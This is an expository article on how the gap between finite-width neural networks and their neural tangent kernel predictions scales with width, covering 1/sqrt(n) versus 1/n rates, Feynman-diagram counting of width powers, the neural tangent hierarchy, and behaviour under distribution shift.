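# Finite-width corrections to neural tangent kernel predictions: how the gap scales with width and whether the scaling holds out of distribution

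## What the neural tangent kernel predicts and how the gap is measured

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that maps an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, to an output using adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights. It has one or more hidden layers between the input and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to it. A common choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width $n$ is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a set of examples.

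A trained network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, so there is generally no formula for its predictions, but very wide networks are an exception. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that training a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, becomes a form of kernel regression as the layers become infinitely wide. Kernel regression is an older and much simpler method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They named the measure for these networks the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It has an explicit formula, so one can calculate the infinitely wide network's predictions without training.

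Actual networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, and their predictions differ from those calculated from the neural tangent kernel. How quickly the difference shrinks as the width $n$ grows, and whether it shrinks as quickly on inputs unlike the training data, depends a good deal on which difference one measures. Rates of $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ can therefore both be correct for the same networks.

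### From gradient descent to a prediction formula

Take $m$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and let the error be $\frac12\sum_j (y_j-f(x_j))^2$. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights in effect flow continuously, with velocity equal to minus the gradient of the error:

$$\dot\theta_t=\sum_{j}\big(y_j-f_t(x_j)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_j).$$

The output at any input $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set, changes only because the weights change. By the chain rule its velocity is the inner product of $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$ with $\dot\theta_t$:

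$$\dot f_t(x)=\sum_{j}\Theta_t(x,x_j)\,\big(y_j-f_t(x_j)\big),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

The inner product $\Theta_t$ is the NTK. The remaining error on example $j$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to $\Theta_t(x,x_j)$, so examples with a large kernel value have a large influence. This derivation is exact and so far assumes nothing about width. But $\Theta_t$ depends on the weights, so it is random at initialization and changes during training.

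Suppose that it stayed put. The equation would then be a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, which Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey with the same main title, solve in a few lines. Write $\Theta$ for the $m\times m$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $\Theta(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $y$ for the vector of labels. The errors on the training set decay as $e^{-\Theta t}$, and if $\Theta$ is invertible, long training leads to

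$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The term before the bracket is the usual "NTK prediction", which is the test-train kernel times the inverse train kernel times the labels. The bracketed term is left over from the random function $f_0$ that the network computed before training. It is zero at the training inputs and generally nonzero elsewhere.

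There are two different kernels one might put into this formula. With a finite network's own initial kernel $\hat\Theta_0$, it describes the linearized network, the first-order Taylor expansion $f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$, which is linear in the weights though not in $x$. With the limiting kernel of an infinitely wide network, it describes the infinite-width predictor. The initial function $f_0$ is in that limit a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and some covariance $K$. The bracket then averages to zero over initializations, so the mean prediction is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$, and the variance is

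$$\sigma^2(x)=K(x,x)-2\,\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}K(X,x)+\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}K\,\Theta^{-1}\Theta(X,x).$$

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derive both formulas in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, along with versions for every moment of training. The variance contains no factor of $1/n$, so two networks with different random initializations disagree at a test point even at infinite width. Subtracting the mean NTK prediction from a single ordinary network's output therefore leaves a difference that doesn't shrink to zero as width grows. A simple remedy is to store the initial network and subtract its output throughout, which removes the bracketed term. The experiments in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) use this remedy.

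### Why infinite width fixes the kernel

The smallest example already shows the mechanism. Golikov and colleagues take a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i x),$$

where all the $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Differentiating with respect to each weight and summing the products gives

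$$\hat\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\phi(w_ix)\phi(w_ix')+a_i^2\,\phi'(w_ix)\phi'(w_ix')\,xx'\Big).$$

At initialization, the kernel is an average of $n$ independent terms, one per hidden unit, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value as $n$ grows. It also stays nearly constant during training when $n$ is large, because the derivative of the output with respect to each weight contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Each weight therefore moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$, and each term of the average barely changes. The output still moves by a finite amount, because $n$ weights each contribute about $1/\sqrt n$ (the movement) times $1/\sqrt n$ (the effect of that movement).

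Jacot and colleagues extend this argument to deep networks layer by layer. One theorem shows that the initial kernel converges in probability to a deterministic limit, and another shows that the kernel stays at that limit over a fixed period of training if $\phi$ is smooth enough. Their proofs take the layer widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first, although nobody widens networks this way in practice. Neither theorem, as stated, gives a convergence rate.

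Their experiments show the approach to the limit only qualitatively, because each comparison uses two widths, too few to fit an exponent. Across ten random initializations per width, the NTK of a network with three hidden layers varied visibly less at width 10,000 than at width 500, while its average was nearly the same at both. After 200 training steps, the kernel had grown noticeably at width 500 and hardly changed at width 10,000. In another test, on four training points, the distribution of trained outputs already resembled the theoretical Gaussian at width 50.

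The factor $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum defines the NTK parameterization. The standard parameterization omits it and gives the output weights an initial variance of $1/n$ instead. Both networks start as the same random function, but their gradients differ. The standard kernel is a sum over units rather than an average, so it grows in proportion to $n$, and a learning rate that shrinks with width compensates. Lee and colleagues note that the two schemes train identically if the learning rate for each group of weights is rescaled by a width-dependent factor. Jacot and colleagues compare their learning rate of 1.0 to a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the standard parameterization still dominates in practice, typically with larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows,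 which plausibly explains why practical networks depart from kernel behaviour. The NTK prediction therefore assumes a suitably small learning rate as well as a large width.

Feature-learning parameterizations (mean-field scaling and muP, its extension to deep networks) divide the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and raise the learning rate to match, so that the network's representations keep changing even at infinite width. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) defines the output as a sum over units divided by $\gamma n$. A constant $\gamma$ gives feature learning, and a $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ recovers the NTK case, where the kernel is fixed.

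### Four quantities that go by the name of "the gap"

*Kernel dispersion* is the spread of the NTK across untrained networks with different random weights. It involves neither the linearized network nor any prediction. For a single network, the corresponding quantity is the distance between its initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel, which is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. The average kernel over many draws can also differ slightly from the infinite-width kernel, by a separate offset of order $1/n$. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, calculated this offset for networks with GeLU units (a smooth relative of ReLU), and the result closely matched averages over 100,000 random networks from a width of about 20 upwards. They also proved that for ReLU the average of a diagonal entry $\Theta(x,x)$ has no offset at any width, although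 the entry still varies between individual networks.

*Kernel change* is the difference between a network's tangent kernel before and after training. Lee and colleagues proved an upper bound on it of order $1/\sqrt n$. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, the measured change fell at a rate closer to $1/n$. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derived $1/n$ for the average change from a conjecture that they proved only in special cases. These results are consistent with the bound, which allows the change to fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

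The *prediction gap* is a difference between outputs, and it can be measured in three ways. The first compares a single trained network with its linearization, the Taylor expansion around its own starting point. Both have the same $f_0$ and the same initial kernel, so the effect of the random start largely cancels, leaving the effect of kernel change. Lee and colleagues proved that this gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ at every moment of training, for a learning rate below a stated threshold and test inputs of length at most 1. The second compares a single network with the infinite-width mean. This gap also includes the effect of kernel dispersion and, unless the initial output is subtracted, the leftover bracket, which does not shrink. Lee and colleagues observed the effect of dispersion when calculations with a network's own initial kernel tracked its training better than calculations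 with the infinite-width kernel. The third compares the *average* output of many networks with the infinite-width mean. Averaging cancels most of the random scatter and leaves a systematic offset.

Finally, the *loss gap* is the difference in test loss between the finite network and the linearized or infinite-width predictor. It can be computed for a single network, usually averaged over random draws, or for an ensemble, by averaging the networks' outputs before computing the loss. Unlike a distance, the loss gap can be positive or negative. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), ensembles of fully connected networks roughly matched the kernel's accuracy, while ensembles of one type of convolutional network did better than the best kernel. The loss gap can also be zero when the predictions differ, because errors on different inputs can offset each other.

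### A worked example at widths 100 and 400

Suppose that a kernel entry $\hat\Theta$ is the average of $n$ independent terms, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Its variance is $s^2/n$, so its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt n$. Now pass it through a smooth function $g$, as happens whenever one computes a prediction from a kernel. Expanding around $\mu$,

$$g(\hat\Theta)\approx g(\mu)+g'(\mu)(\hat\Theta-\mu)+\tfrac12 g''(\mu)(\hat\Theta-\mu)^2.$$

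For a single network, the term with $g'$ dominates and is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Averaged over many networks, this term is zero because the errors in $\hat\Theta$ average to zero. The remaining bias, $\tfrac12 g''(\mu)\,s^2/n$, comes from the squared term.

For the one-hidden-layer network above, with ReLU units and $x=x'=1$, each term in the kernel equals $w_i^2+a_i^2$ when $w_i$ is positive and zero otherwise, which gives $\mu=1$ and $s^2=3$. Suppose we subtract the initial output and train the linearized network for one unit of time on a single input, $x=1$, with label 1. The remaining error is $e^{-\hat\Theta}$, compared with $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ at infinite width. Here we can calculate the averages exactly, without the Taylor expansion. The loss in the table is the square of the remaining error.

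| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 400 | Shrinks by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the kernel entry | 0.173 | 0.087 | 2 |
| Variance of the kernel entry | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the remaining error | 0.064 | 0.032 | 2 |
| Bias of the average remaining error | 0.0055 | 0.0014 | 4 |
| Loss gap of one network, averaged over draws | 0.0081 | 0.0020 | 4 |
| Loss gap of an infinitely large ensemble | 0.0041 | 0.0010 | 4 |

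Quadrupling the width $n$ halves the quantities in some rows and quarters those in others, although every row describes the same networks. The distance from the limit scales as $1/\sqrt n$ when measured on one trained network at each width, while a variance, a bias or an average loss scales as $1/n$. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports both scalings for one set of experiments, in which the variance of the trained output fell as $1/n$ and its fluctuations therefore fell as $1/\sqrt n$.

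The table also shows how hard the bias is to measure. Averaging $E$ independent networks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt E$ but does not change the bias. The scatter of the average falls to the size of the bias only with about 135 networks at width 100 and about 535 at width 400. An ensemble of 20, as in the experiments just mentioned, would here leave a scatter of 0.014 at width 100, more than twice the bias. A plot of small-ensemble averages against width may well show leftover noise, and so give the scaling exponent of the noise instead of the bias. Measuring the bias therefore takes a large sample, such as the 100,000 networks Guillen and colleagues used.

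The last two rows bear on a disagreement in the literature. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) argues that the loss gap of a single network trained close to its kernel limit scales as $1/n$, while the gap of an ensemble average shrinks faster because the kernel's fluctuations average out. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) argues that the average prediction is itself off by order $1/n$ (for feature-learning networks, measured against their own limit), and that this contributes to the loss at the same order as the variance. In the toy calculation, ensembling halves the loss gap but leaves the exponent at 1, which favours the second view. The calculation concerns a training loss partway through training, not a test loss, but the squared term that survives ensembling appears wherever a prediction depends nonlinearly on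 the kernel, as $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$ does. Ensembling could still remove nearly all of the visible gap in a problem where the variance is much larger than the bias.

### Exponent, prefactor and shifted inputs

If a gap behaves like $A/n^a$, the exponent $a$ describes how fast it shrinks as the width $n$ grows, and the prefactor $A$ describes how large it is. Halving the gap requires four times the width if $a=1/2$ and twice the width if $a=1$. The prefactor determines whether the gap matters at practical widths, but a method that finds the exponent may not find $A$. Dyer and Gur-Ari state this limitation of their own technique, which bounds the power of $n$ but does not produce the prefactor.

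The distinction matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the distributions of training and test data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) draws training inputs from a distribution $p(x)$ and averages the squared test error over another distribution $\tilde p(x)$, with the same target function in both. This is covariate shift, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines as a change in the input distribution that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. Whatever the shift, the prediction gap depends on the test inputs but not the test labels, while the loss gap depends on both.

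At any one fixed test input there is a simple reason to expect the exponent to survive a shift: the kernel is an average over $n$ hidden units wherever $x$ lies. The prefactor has no such protection. In the ReLU example, $\hat\Theta(x,x)$ is exactly $x^2$ times its value at 1, so its standard deviation is $x^2\sqrt{3/n}$. At $x=10$ it is a hundred times larger than at $x=1$ for every width, and bringing it back down would take ten thousand times as many units. A plot of the logarithm of the spread against the logarithm of the width would show two parallel lines, with the same slope and very different heights. (Relative to the size of the entry, nothing has changed.)

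The scaling is harder to establish for an average over a shifted test distribution than at a fixed point. Even if the gap at each $x$ is close to $A(x)/n^a$ once $n$ is large enough, the average follows the same law only if $A(x)$ has a finite average under $\tilde p$ and the $n$ required does not grow too quickly as $x$ moves away from the training data. The bound of Lee and colleagues covers test inputs of length at most 1, so it does not show whether either condition holds for longer inputs.

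## Fully connected networks: the derivation of the 1/width correction

Lee and colleagues measured a kernel change that shrank at close to $1/n$, although their theorem guarantees only $1/\sqrt n$. Later the same year, Dyer and Gur-Ari derived the $1/n$ rate with a method for counting powers of $n$.

### The proved bound and the measured rate

The proof starts from how far the weights travel. If the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the infinite-width kernel matrix is positive, the training error decays exponentially, so the weights move only a limited distance in total. In the standard parameterization this distance is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. The network's gradients change at most in proportion to it, and the kernel is a product of gradients, so at every time $t$

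$$\|\hat\Theta_t-\hat\Theta_0\|\le \frac{C\,R_0}{\lambda_{\min}\sqrt n},$$

where $R_0$ bounds the initial error and $C$ depends on the depth, the training set and the initial variances, but not on the width. Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for comparing the solutions of two similar differential equations, then turns this bound on the kernel into a bound of the same order on the output.

The theorem assumes that the hidden layers have equal widths (or widths in fixed ratios), that the training inputs are distinct, and that the slope of $\phi$ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. ReLU fails the last condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

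The main experiment still used ReLU, in networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 handwritten MNIST digits. Lee and colleagues trained for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps at a learning rate of 1.0. At each width they recorded the relative change (the size of the change divided by the initial size) of the kernel and of every weight matrix. The relative change fell as $1/\sqrt n$ for the input and output weights and as $1/n$ for the weights between hidden layers. They state these rates, like the rate for the kernel, without fitted values or error bars.

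The two rates for the weights follow from the shapes of the matrices. In the NTK parameterization, the total movement of the weights is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the width $n$. A matrix between two hidden layers has $n^2$ entries of order 1, so its norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about $n$. The input and output matrices each have $n$ times a fixed number of entries, so their norms are about $\sqrt n$. Dividing the constant by these norms bounds the relative movement at order $1/n$ for the matrices between hidden layers and $1/\sqrt n$ for the input and output matrices. The first rate is smaller because the norm is larger, so the weights between hidden layers need not move any less in absolute terms.

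Lee and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks with three hidden layers of tanh units, and on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on 128 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. They also measured the root-mean-square difference between the outputs of trained networks and their linearizations. This gap shrank with width in fully connected networks with 1 to 16 hidden layers, and in the convolutional and residual networks they tried. It grew with the size of the training set, which they varied from 32 to 4,096 images.

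The one-hidden-layer network $f(x)=n^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i\phi(w_ix)$ shows where the proof loses a factor of $\sqrt n$. During training, the kernel's velocity is a sum over the $n$ hidden units of terms of size $n^{-3/2}$. The proof uses inequalities between norms, which ignore cancellation between these terms, so it gets the rate in the theorem, $n^{-1/2}$, as if all the terms had the same sign. But each term contains an odd power of $a_i$, and the $a_i$ start with random signs, so the sum is typically only $\sqrt n$ times as large as one term, which makes the velocity of order $1/n$. Training aligns the signs slightly, because each $a_i$ moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ in a direction that depends on its own unit. This adds $n$ aligned terms of size $n^{-3/2}\cdot n^{-1/2}$, which also sum to order $1/n$.

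### Counting powers of the width

Dyer and Gur-Ari count these powers for networks of any depth. Their basic object is a *correlation function*, an average over random initial weights of a product of several factors. Each factor is the output $f$ at some input or a derivative of $f$ with respect to the weights. The derivative indices come in pairs, and each pair is summed over all the weights in the network. The average kernel is an example:

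$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\Theta_0(x,x')\big]=\sum_\mu\mathbb E\big[\partial_\mu f(x)\,\partial_\mu f(x')\big].$$

To find how a correlation function scales with $n$, draw a vertex for each factor and an edge between any two factors that share a summed index. The connected pieces of this drawing, the cluster graph, are called clusters, and a single unconnected vertex counts as one. If there are $v$ vertices, $c_{\rm even}$ clusters with an even number of vertices and $c_{\rm odd}$ clusters with an odd number, the rule is that the correlation function is at most of order $n^s$, with

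$$s=c_{\rm even}+\frac{c_{\rm odd}}2-\frac v2 .$$

For $\mathbb E[f(x)f(x')]$, the two vertices are isolated, so they form two odd clusters and $s=0+1-1=0$. For the average kernel, the shared index joins the two vertices into one even cluster, so $s=1+0-1=0$. Both quantities have a finite limit at infinite width, as expected.

A linear network, in which $\phi(z)=z$, shows where the rule comes from. With one hidden layer and input 1, the output is $f=n^{-1/2}\sum_ia_iw_i$, and its fourth moment is

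$$\mathbb E[f^4]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\mathbb E[a_ia_ja_ka_l]\;\mathbb E[w_iw_jw_kw_l].$$

By Isserlis' theorem, the average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all ways of pairing them. Four variables can be paired in three ways, so there are nine combinations of a pairing of the $a$'s with a pairing of the $w$'s. In three of them the two pairings match, which leaves two free indices, so each contributes $n^2$. In the other six the pairings force all four indices to be equal, so each contributes $n$. The total is $3n^2+6n$, and dividing by the normalization $n^2$ gives $\mathbb E[f^4]=3+6/n$, where 3 is the value for a Gaussian variable of variance 1 and $6/n$ is the finite-width correction.

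Each combination corresponds to a Feynman diagram, a drawing physicists use to organize averages over Gaussian variables. Every factor of $f$ contributes $n^{-1/2}$ and every connected piece of the diagram contributes $n$. The sum $\sum_k(\partial a_i/\partial a_k)(\partial a_j/\partial a_k)$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, as is the average $\mathbb E[a_ia_j]$, so a shared derivative index acts as a required pairing. All factors in a cluster therefore belong to the same piece of the diagram. Every piece contains an even number of factors, because each factor brings one output weight and these weights must pair up. An even cluster can form a piece by itself, but an odd cluster has to join another odd one. There are thus at most $c_{\rm even}+c_{\rm odd}/2$ pieces, which gives the formula for $s$.

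With more hidden layers, each intermediate weight has two indices, which makes the free indices harder to count. Dyer and Gur-Ari use 't Hooft's 1974 technique of treating a diagram as a surface divided into polygons. They find that a connected piece with $v$ factors still contributes at most $n^{1-v/2}$, so depth does not change the exponent.

### Why the kernel moves by order 1/n

By the chain rule, the kernel's velocity during gradient descent is

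$$\frac{d}{dt}\hat\Theta_t(x,x')=\sum_jO_3(x,x',x_j)\,\big(y_j-f_t(x_j)\big),\qquad O_3(x,x',x_j)=\nabla_\theta\hat\Theta_t(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x_j).$$

Since $\hat\Theta_t$ is itself a product of two gradients, $O_3$ is a sum of two terms, one of which is

$$\sum_{\mu,\nu}\partial_\mu\partial_\nu f(x)\;\partial_\mu f(x')\;\partial_\nu f(x_j),$$

and the other has $x$ and $x'$ exchanged. Now average the velocity over initializations. The part with the label $y_j$ averages to zero, because reversing the sign of every output weight reverses the sign of $O_3$ and leaves the distribution of weights unchanged. The part with $f_t(x_j)$ has four factors. The indices $\mu$ and $\nu$ join three of them into a cluster, and $f(x_j)$ stands alone. With no even clusters, two odd clusters and four vertices, $s=0+1-2=-1$. At the start of training, the average velocity of the kernel is therefore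 of order $1/n$.

The kernel might still move further if its velocity grew during training. Each further time derivative multiplies the expression by an output or a label and attaches one more gradient to an existing cluster. If that cluster was odd it becomes even, and with the additional output counted as a new odd cluster, $s$ stays the same. If the cluster was even it becomes odd, and $s$ falls by 1. A label only replaces the additional output by a constant, and the resulting terms are no larger. So no time derivative of the kernel exceeds order $1/n$. Summing them in a Taylor series gives

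$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\Theta_t-\hat\Theta_0\big]=O(1/n)$$

for any fixed time $t$, provided that the kernel is an analytic function of time and that one may exchange the Taylor series with the limit of large width.

The same counting gives an average squared change of order $1/n^2$. A typical network's kernel therefore also moves by about $1/n$, so the small average change doesn't come from positive and negative changes cancelling across networks.

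### The hierarchy and its first-order solution

The equation for the kernel contains $O_3$, which changes during training too. Its velocity involves a quantity with four inputs, whose velocity involves one with five, and so on:

$$\frac{d}{dt}O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)=\sum_jO_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_j)\,\big(y_j-f_t(x_j)\big),\qquad O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_{s+1})=\nabla_\theta O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_{s+1}),$$

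starting from $O_1=f$ and $O_2=\hat\Theta$. This infinite chain of equations is exact for gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) but useless as it stands, since every equation needs the next.

$O_s$ joins $s$ factors into one cluster, so by the cluster rule it is of order $n^{1-s/2}$ for even $s$ and $n^{(1-s)/2}$ for odd $s$. $O_3$ and $O_4$ are therefore of order $1/n$, while $O_5$ and $O_6$ are of order $1/n^2$. The velocity of $O_4$ is proportional to $O_5$, so at order $1/n$ we can hold $O_4$ at its initial value and ignore $O_s$ for $s>4$. Similarly, holding $\hat\Theta=O_2$ constant gives the linearized network, with an error of order $1/n$.

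With $O_4$ constant, the remaining equations can be solved one after another. Let $r(t)=e^{-\hat\Theta_0t}(y-f_0(X))$ be the linearized network's errors on the training inputs $X$. The kernel at time $t$ is then $\hat\Theta_0+\hat\Theta^{(1)}_t$, up to terms of order $1/n^2$, where

$$\hat\Theta^{(1)}_t(x,x')=\int_0^t\!dt'\sum_jO_3(x,x',x_j)\,r_j(t')+\int_0^t\!dt'\!\int_0^{t'}\!dt''\sum_{j,k}O_4(x,x',x_j,x_k)\,r_j(t')\,r_k(t''),$$

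with $O_3$ and $O_4$ evaluated at initialization. Putting the corrected kernel back into the equation for the output gives, on the training inputs,

$$f_t(X)=f^{\rm lin}_t(X)+e^{-\hat\Theta_0t}\int_0^t\!dt'\,e^{\hat\Theta_0t'}\,\hat\Theta^{(1)}_{t'}\,e^{-\hat\Theta_0t'}\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big)+O(1/n^2).$$

The comparison is between a single network and its own linearization, since $f^{\rm lin}$ uses the network's initial kernel $\hat\Theta_0$. The expansion doesn't cover the $1/\sqrt n$ difference between $\hat\Theta_0$ and the infinite-width kernel, but computing $\hat\Theta_0$ for the network at hand removes that difference.

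On the training inputs this correction disappears at the end of training, because both the network and its linearization reach the labels. At a test input $x$ it generally doesn't. Integrating the equation for $f_t(x)$ to the same order gives the final prediction gap

$$f_\infty(x)-f_\infty^{\rm lin}(x)\approx\int_0^\infty\!\Big[\hat\Theta^{(1)}_t(x,X)-\hat\Theta_0(x,X)\,\hat\Theta_0^{-1}\,\hat\Theta^{(1)}_t(X,X)\Big]\,r(t)\,dt .$$

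The bracket is the difference between the actual change in the kernel between $x$ and the training data and the change one would infer from how the kernel changed among the training data. It is zero if $x$ is a training input. The factor of $1/n$ comes from $O_3$ and $O_4$ for any $x$, and the rest of the formula determines the prefactor.

Slow learning is one cause of a large prefactor. In Dyer and Gur-Ari's expression for the final change of the kernel in terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\hat\Theta_0$, the $O_3$ term contains $1/\lambda_i$ and the $O_4$ term contains $1/(\lambda_i(\lambda_i+\lambda_j))$. Patterns in the training labels that align with eigenvectors with small eigenvalues take longest to fit, and the kernel keeps changing while any error remains.

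Real training takes finite steps, which add further corrections. A step of size $\eta$ changes the output by a term proportional to $\eta$, which the kernel describes, plus terms in $\eta^2$, $\eta^3$ and so on. The terms in $\eta^2$ and $\eta^3$ involve three and four linked factors, so by the cluster rule both are of order $1/n$, while the term in $\eta^4$ is of order $1/n^2$. A finite learning rate therefore changes the prefactor of the $1/n$ correction but not its exponent.

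### A network that can be solved exactly

The linear one-hidden-layer network makes a good check on all this, because the hierarchy can be solved by hand. With input 1, the kernel is $\hat\Theta=\frac1n\sum_i(a_i^2+w_i^2)$. Differentiating gives $O_3=4f/n$ and $O_4=4\hat\Theta/n$, both of order $1/n$, and $O_5=16f/n^2$. For a single training example with label $y$, the equations are

$$\dot f=\hat\Theta\,(y-f),\qquad \dot{\hat\Theta}=\frac4n\,f\,(y-f).$$

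Dividing one by the other shows that $\hat\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ stays constant during training. Since $f$ ends at $y$, the final kernel is

$$\hat\Theta_\infty=\sqrt{\hat\Theta_0^2+\frac{4(y^2-f_0^2)}{n}}\;\approx\;\hat\Theta_0+\frac{2(y^2-f_0^2)}{n\,\hat\Theta_0}.$$

The general first-order formula gives exactly the approximation on the right. For $\hat\Theta_0=2$ (its average value), $f_0=0$ and $y=2$, training raises the kernel by 0.040 at width 100 and by 0.010 at width 400, so quadrupling the width reduces the change to a quarter. At $t=1$, the network's output is about 1.73 and differs from the linearized network's by about $0.41/n$, or 0.004 at width 100.

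Kernel dispersion is much larger than the kernel change. The initial kernel has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$ across random draws, which is 0.2 at width 100 (five times the kernel change) and 0.1 at width 400 (ten times). Lee and colleagues also found that the distance between the initial and infinite-width kernels fell only as $1/\sqrt n$, so the initial draw accounts for a larger share of the remaining error as width grows.

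### How well the exponents fit

To test the rule, Dyer and Gur-Ari computed six correlation functions in networks with three hidden layers, at widths from $2^7=128$ to $2^{13}=8{,}192$. They used random inputs with four components, averaged each function over 1,000 initializations, and fitted the exponent. In the table, a subscript on $f$ marks a derivative, and repeated subscripts are summed over.

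| Average of | Bound on exponent | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f\,f$ | 0 | −0.02 | 0.003 | −0.02 |
| $f\,f\,f\,f$ | 0 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| $f_\mu f_\mu$ (the kernel) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $f_\mu f_\nu f_{\mu\nu}\,f$ (the kernel's velocity) | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| $f_\mu f_\nu f_\rho f_{\mu\nu\rho}$ (part of $O_4$) | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
| $f_\mu f_\nu f_{\mu\nu}\,f_\rho f_\sigma f_{\rho\sigma}$ (part of $O_3$ times part of $O_3$) | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

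The fits agree with the bound to within a few hundredths in every row but the fifth. In that row, the tanh networks match the bound of $1/n$, while the linear and ReLU networks fall off faster, as $1/n^2$. This is consistent with the rule, which gives only an upper bound, and a complete count of the diagrams gives a tight bound in such cases. The faster decay does not make the kernel change smaller than $1/n$, because $O_4$ also contains terms with two second derivatives in place of a third derivative. In the solvable network, where all third derivatives are zero, these terms alone give $O_4=4\hat\Theta/n$.

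The bounds also held when Dyer and Gur-Ari drew the weights from $\{-1,+1\}$ instead of a Gaussian. With these weights, the quantity in the fifth row fell off as $1/n^2$ for tanh networks too (fitted exponent −2.02), so how tight the bound is can depend on the distribution of the initial weights as well as on $\phi$.

The rule is also too loose for kernel dispersion. It bounds the variance of the initial kernel only by a constant, whereas the fitted exponents were −1.01, −1.02 and −0.99. To derive the exponent −1, Dyer and Gur-Ari had to examine the diagrams directly. Subtracting the squared mean removes every disconnected diagram, and the remaining connected diagrams are of order $1/n$. They completed this argument for deep linear networks.

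Dyer and Gur-Ari also tested the kernel change in trained networks, using two classes of MNIST digits with 1,000 images per class. After 1,024 steps, the change in a randomly chosen kernel entry, averaged over 100 initializations, followed $1/n$ closely for several choices of $\phi$. In a more demanding test, they used the first-order formulas to predict the whole course of a single training run on 10 images per class. The predicted outputs and kernel entries matched the measured ones very well in wide networks and reasonably well at modest widths. These runs used smooth functions $\phi$ because the derivation requires differentiating through $\phi$ repeatedly, which they regard as suspect for ReLU.

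### What has a proof

The cluster rule is a conjecture in general. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks of any depth, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth $\phi$, and for deep ReLU networks when all the inputs in the correlation function are the same. The ReLU proof treats the pattern of active and inactive units as independent of the weights, which is valid at a single input but fails with two different inputs. Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the Asymptotics of Wide Networks with Polynomial Activations*, later proved the conjecture for deep networks with polynomial $\phi$.

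Proving the rule does not justify extending the result from initialization to training, where the argument above exchanged a Taylor series with a limit. For deep linear networks, the exchange is valid because the series is finite. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the $1/n$ kernel change for these networks under stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, reached the exponent 1 for deep nonlinear networks without the conjecture. They derived the same chain of equations, which they named the neural tangent hierarchy, and proved bounds on its terms that hold with high probability for a single random network. Their main result for the kernel is that

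$$\Big|\frac{d}{dt}\hat\Theta_t(x_i,x_j)\Big|\le \frac{C\,(1+t)\,(\ln n)^{C}}{n}$$

for all pairs of training inputs and some constant $C$. The two parts of the factor $1+t$ match the two effects in the one-hidden-layer network above. $O_3$ starts at order $1/n$ because of its random signs, and $O_4$ then adds to it at a rate of order $1/n$.

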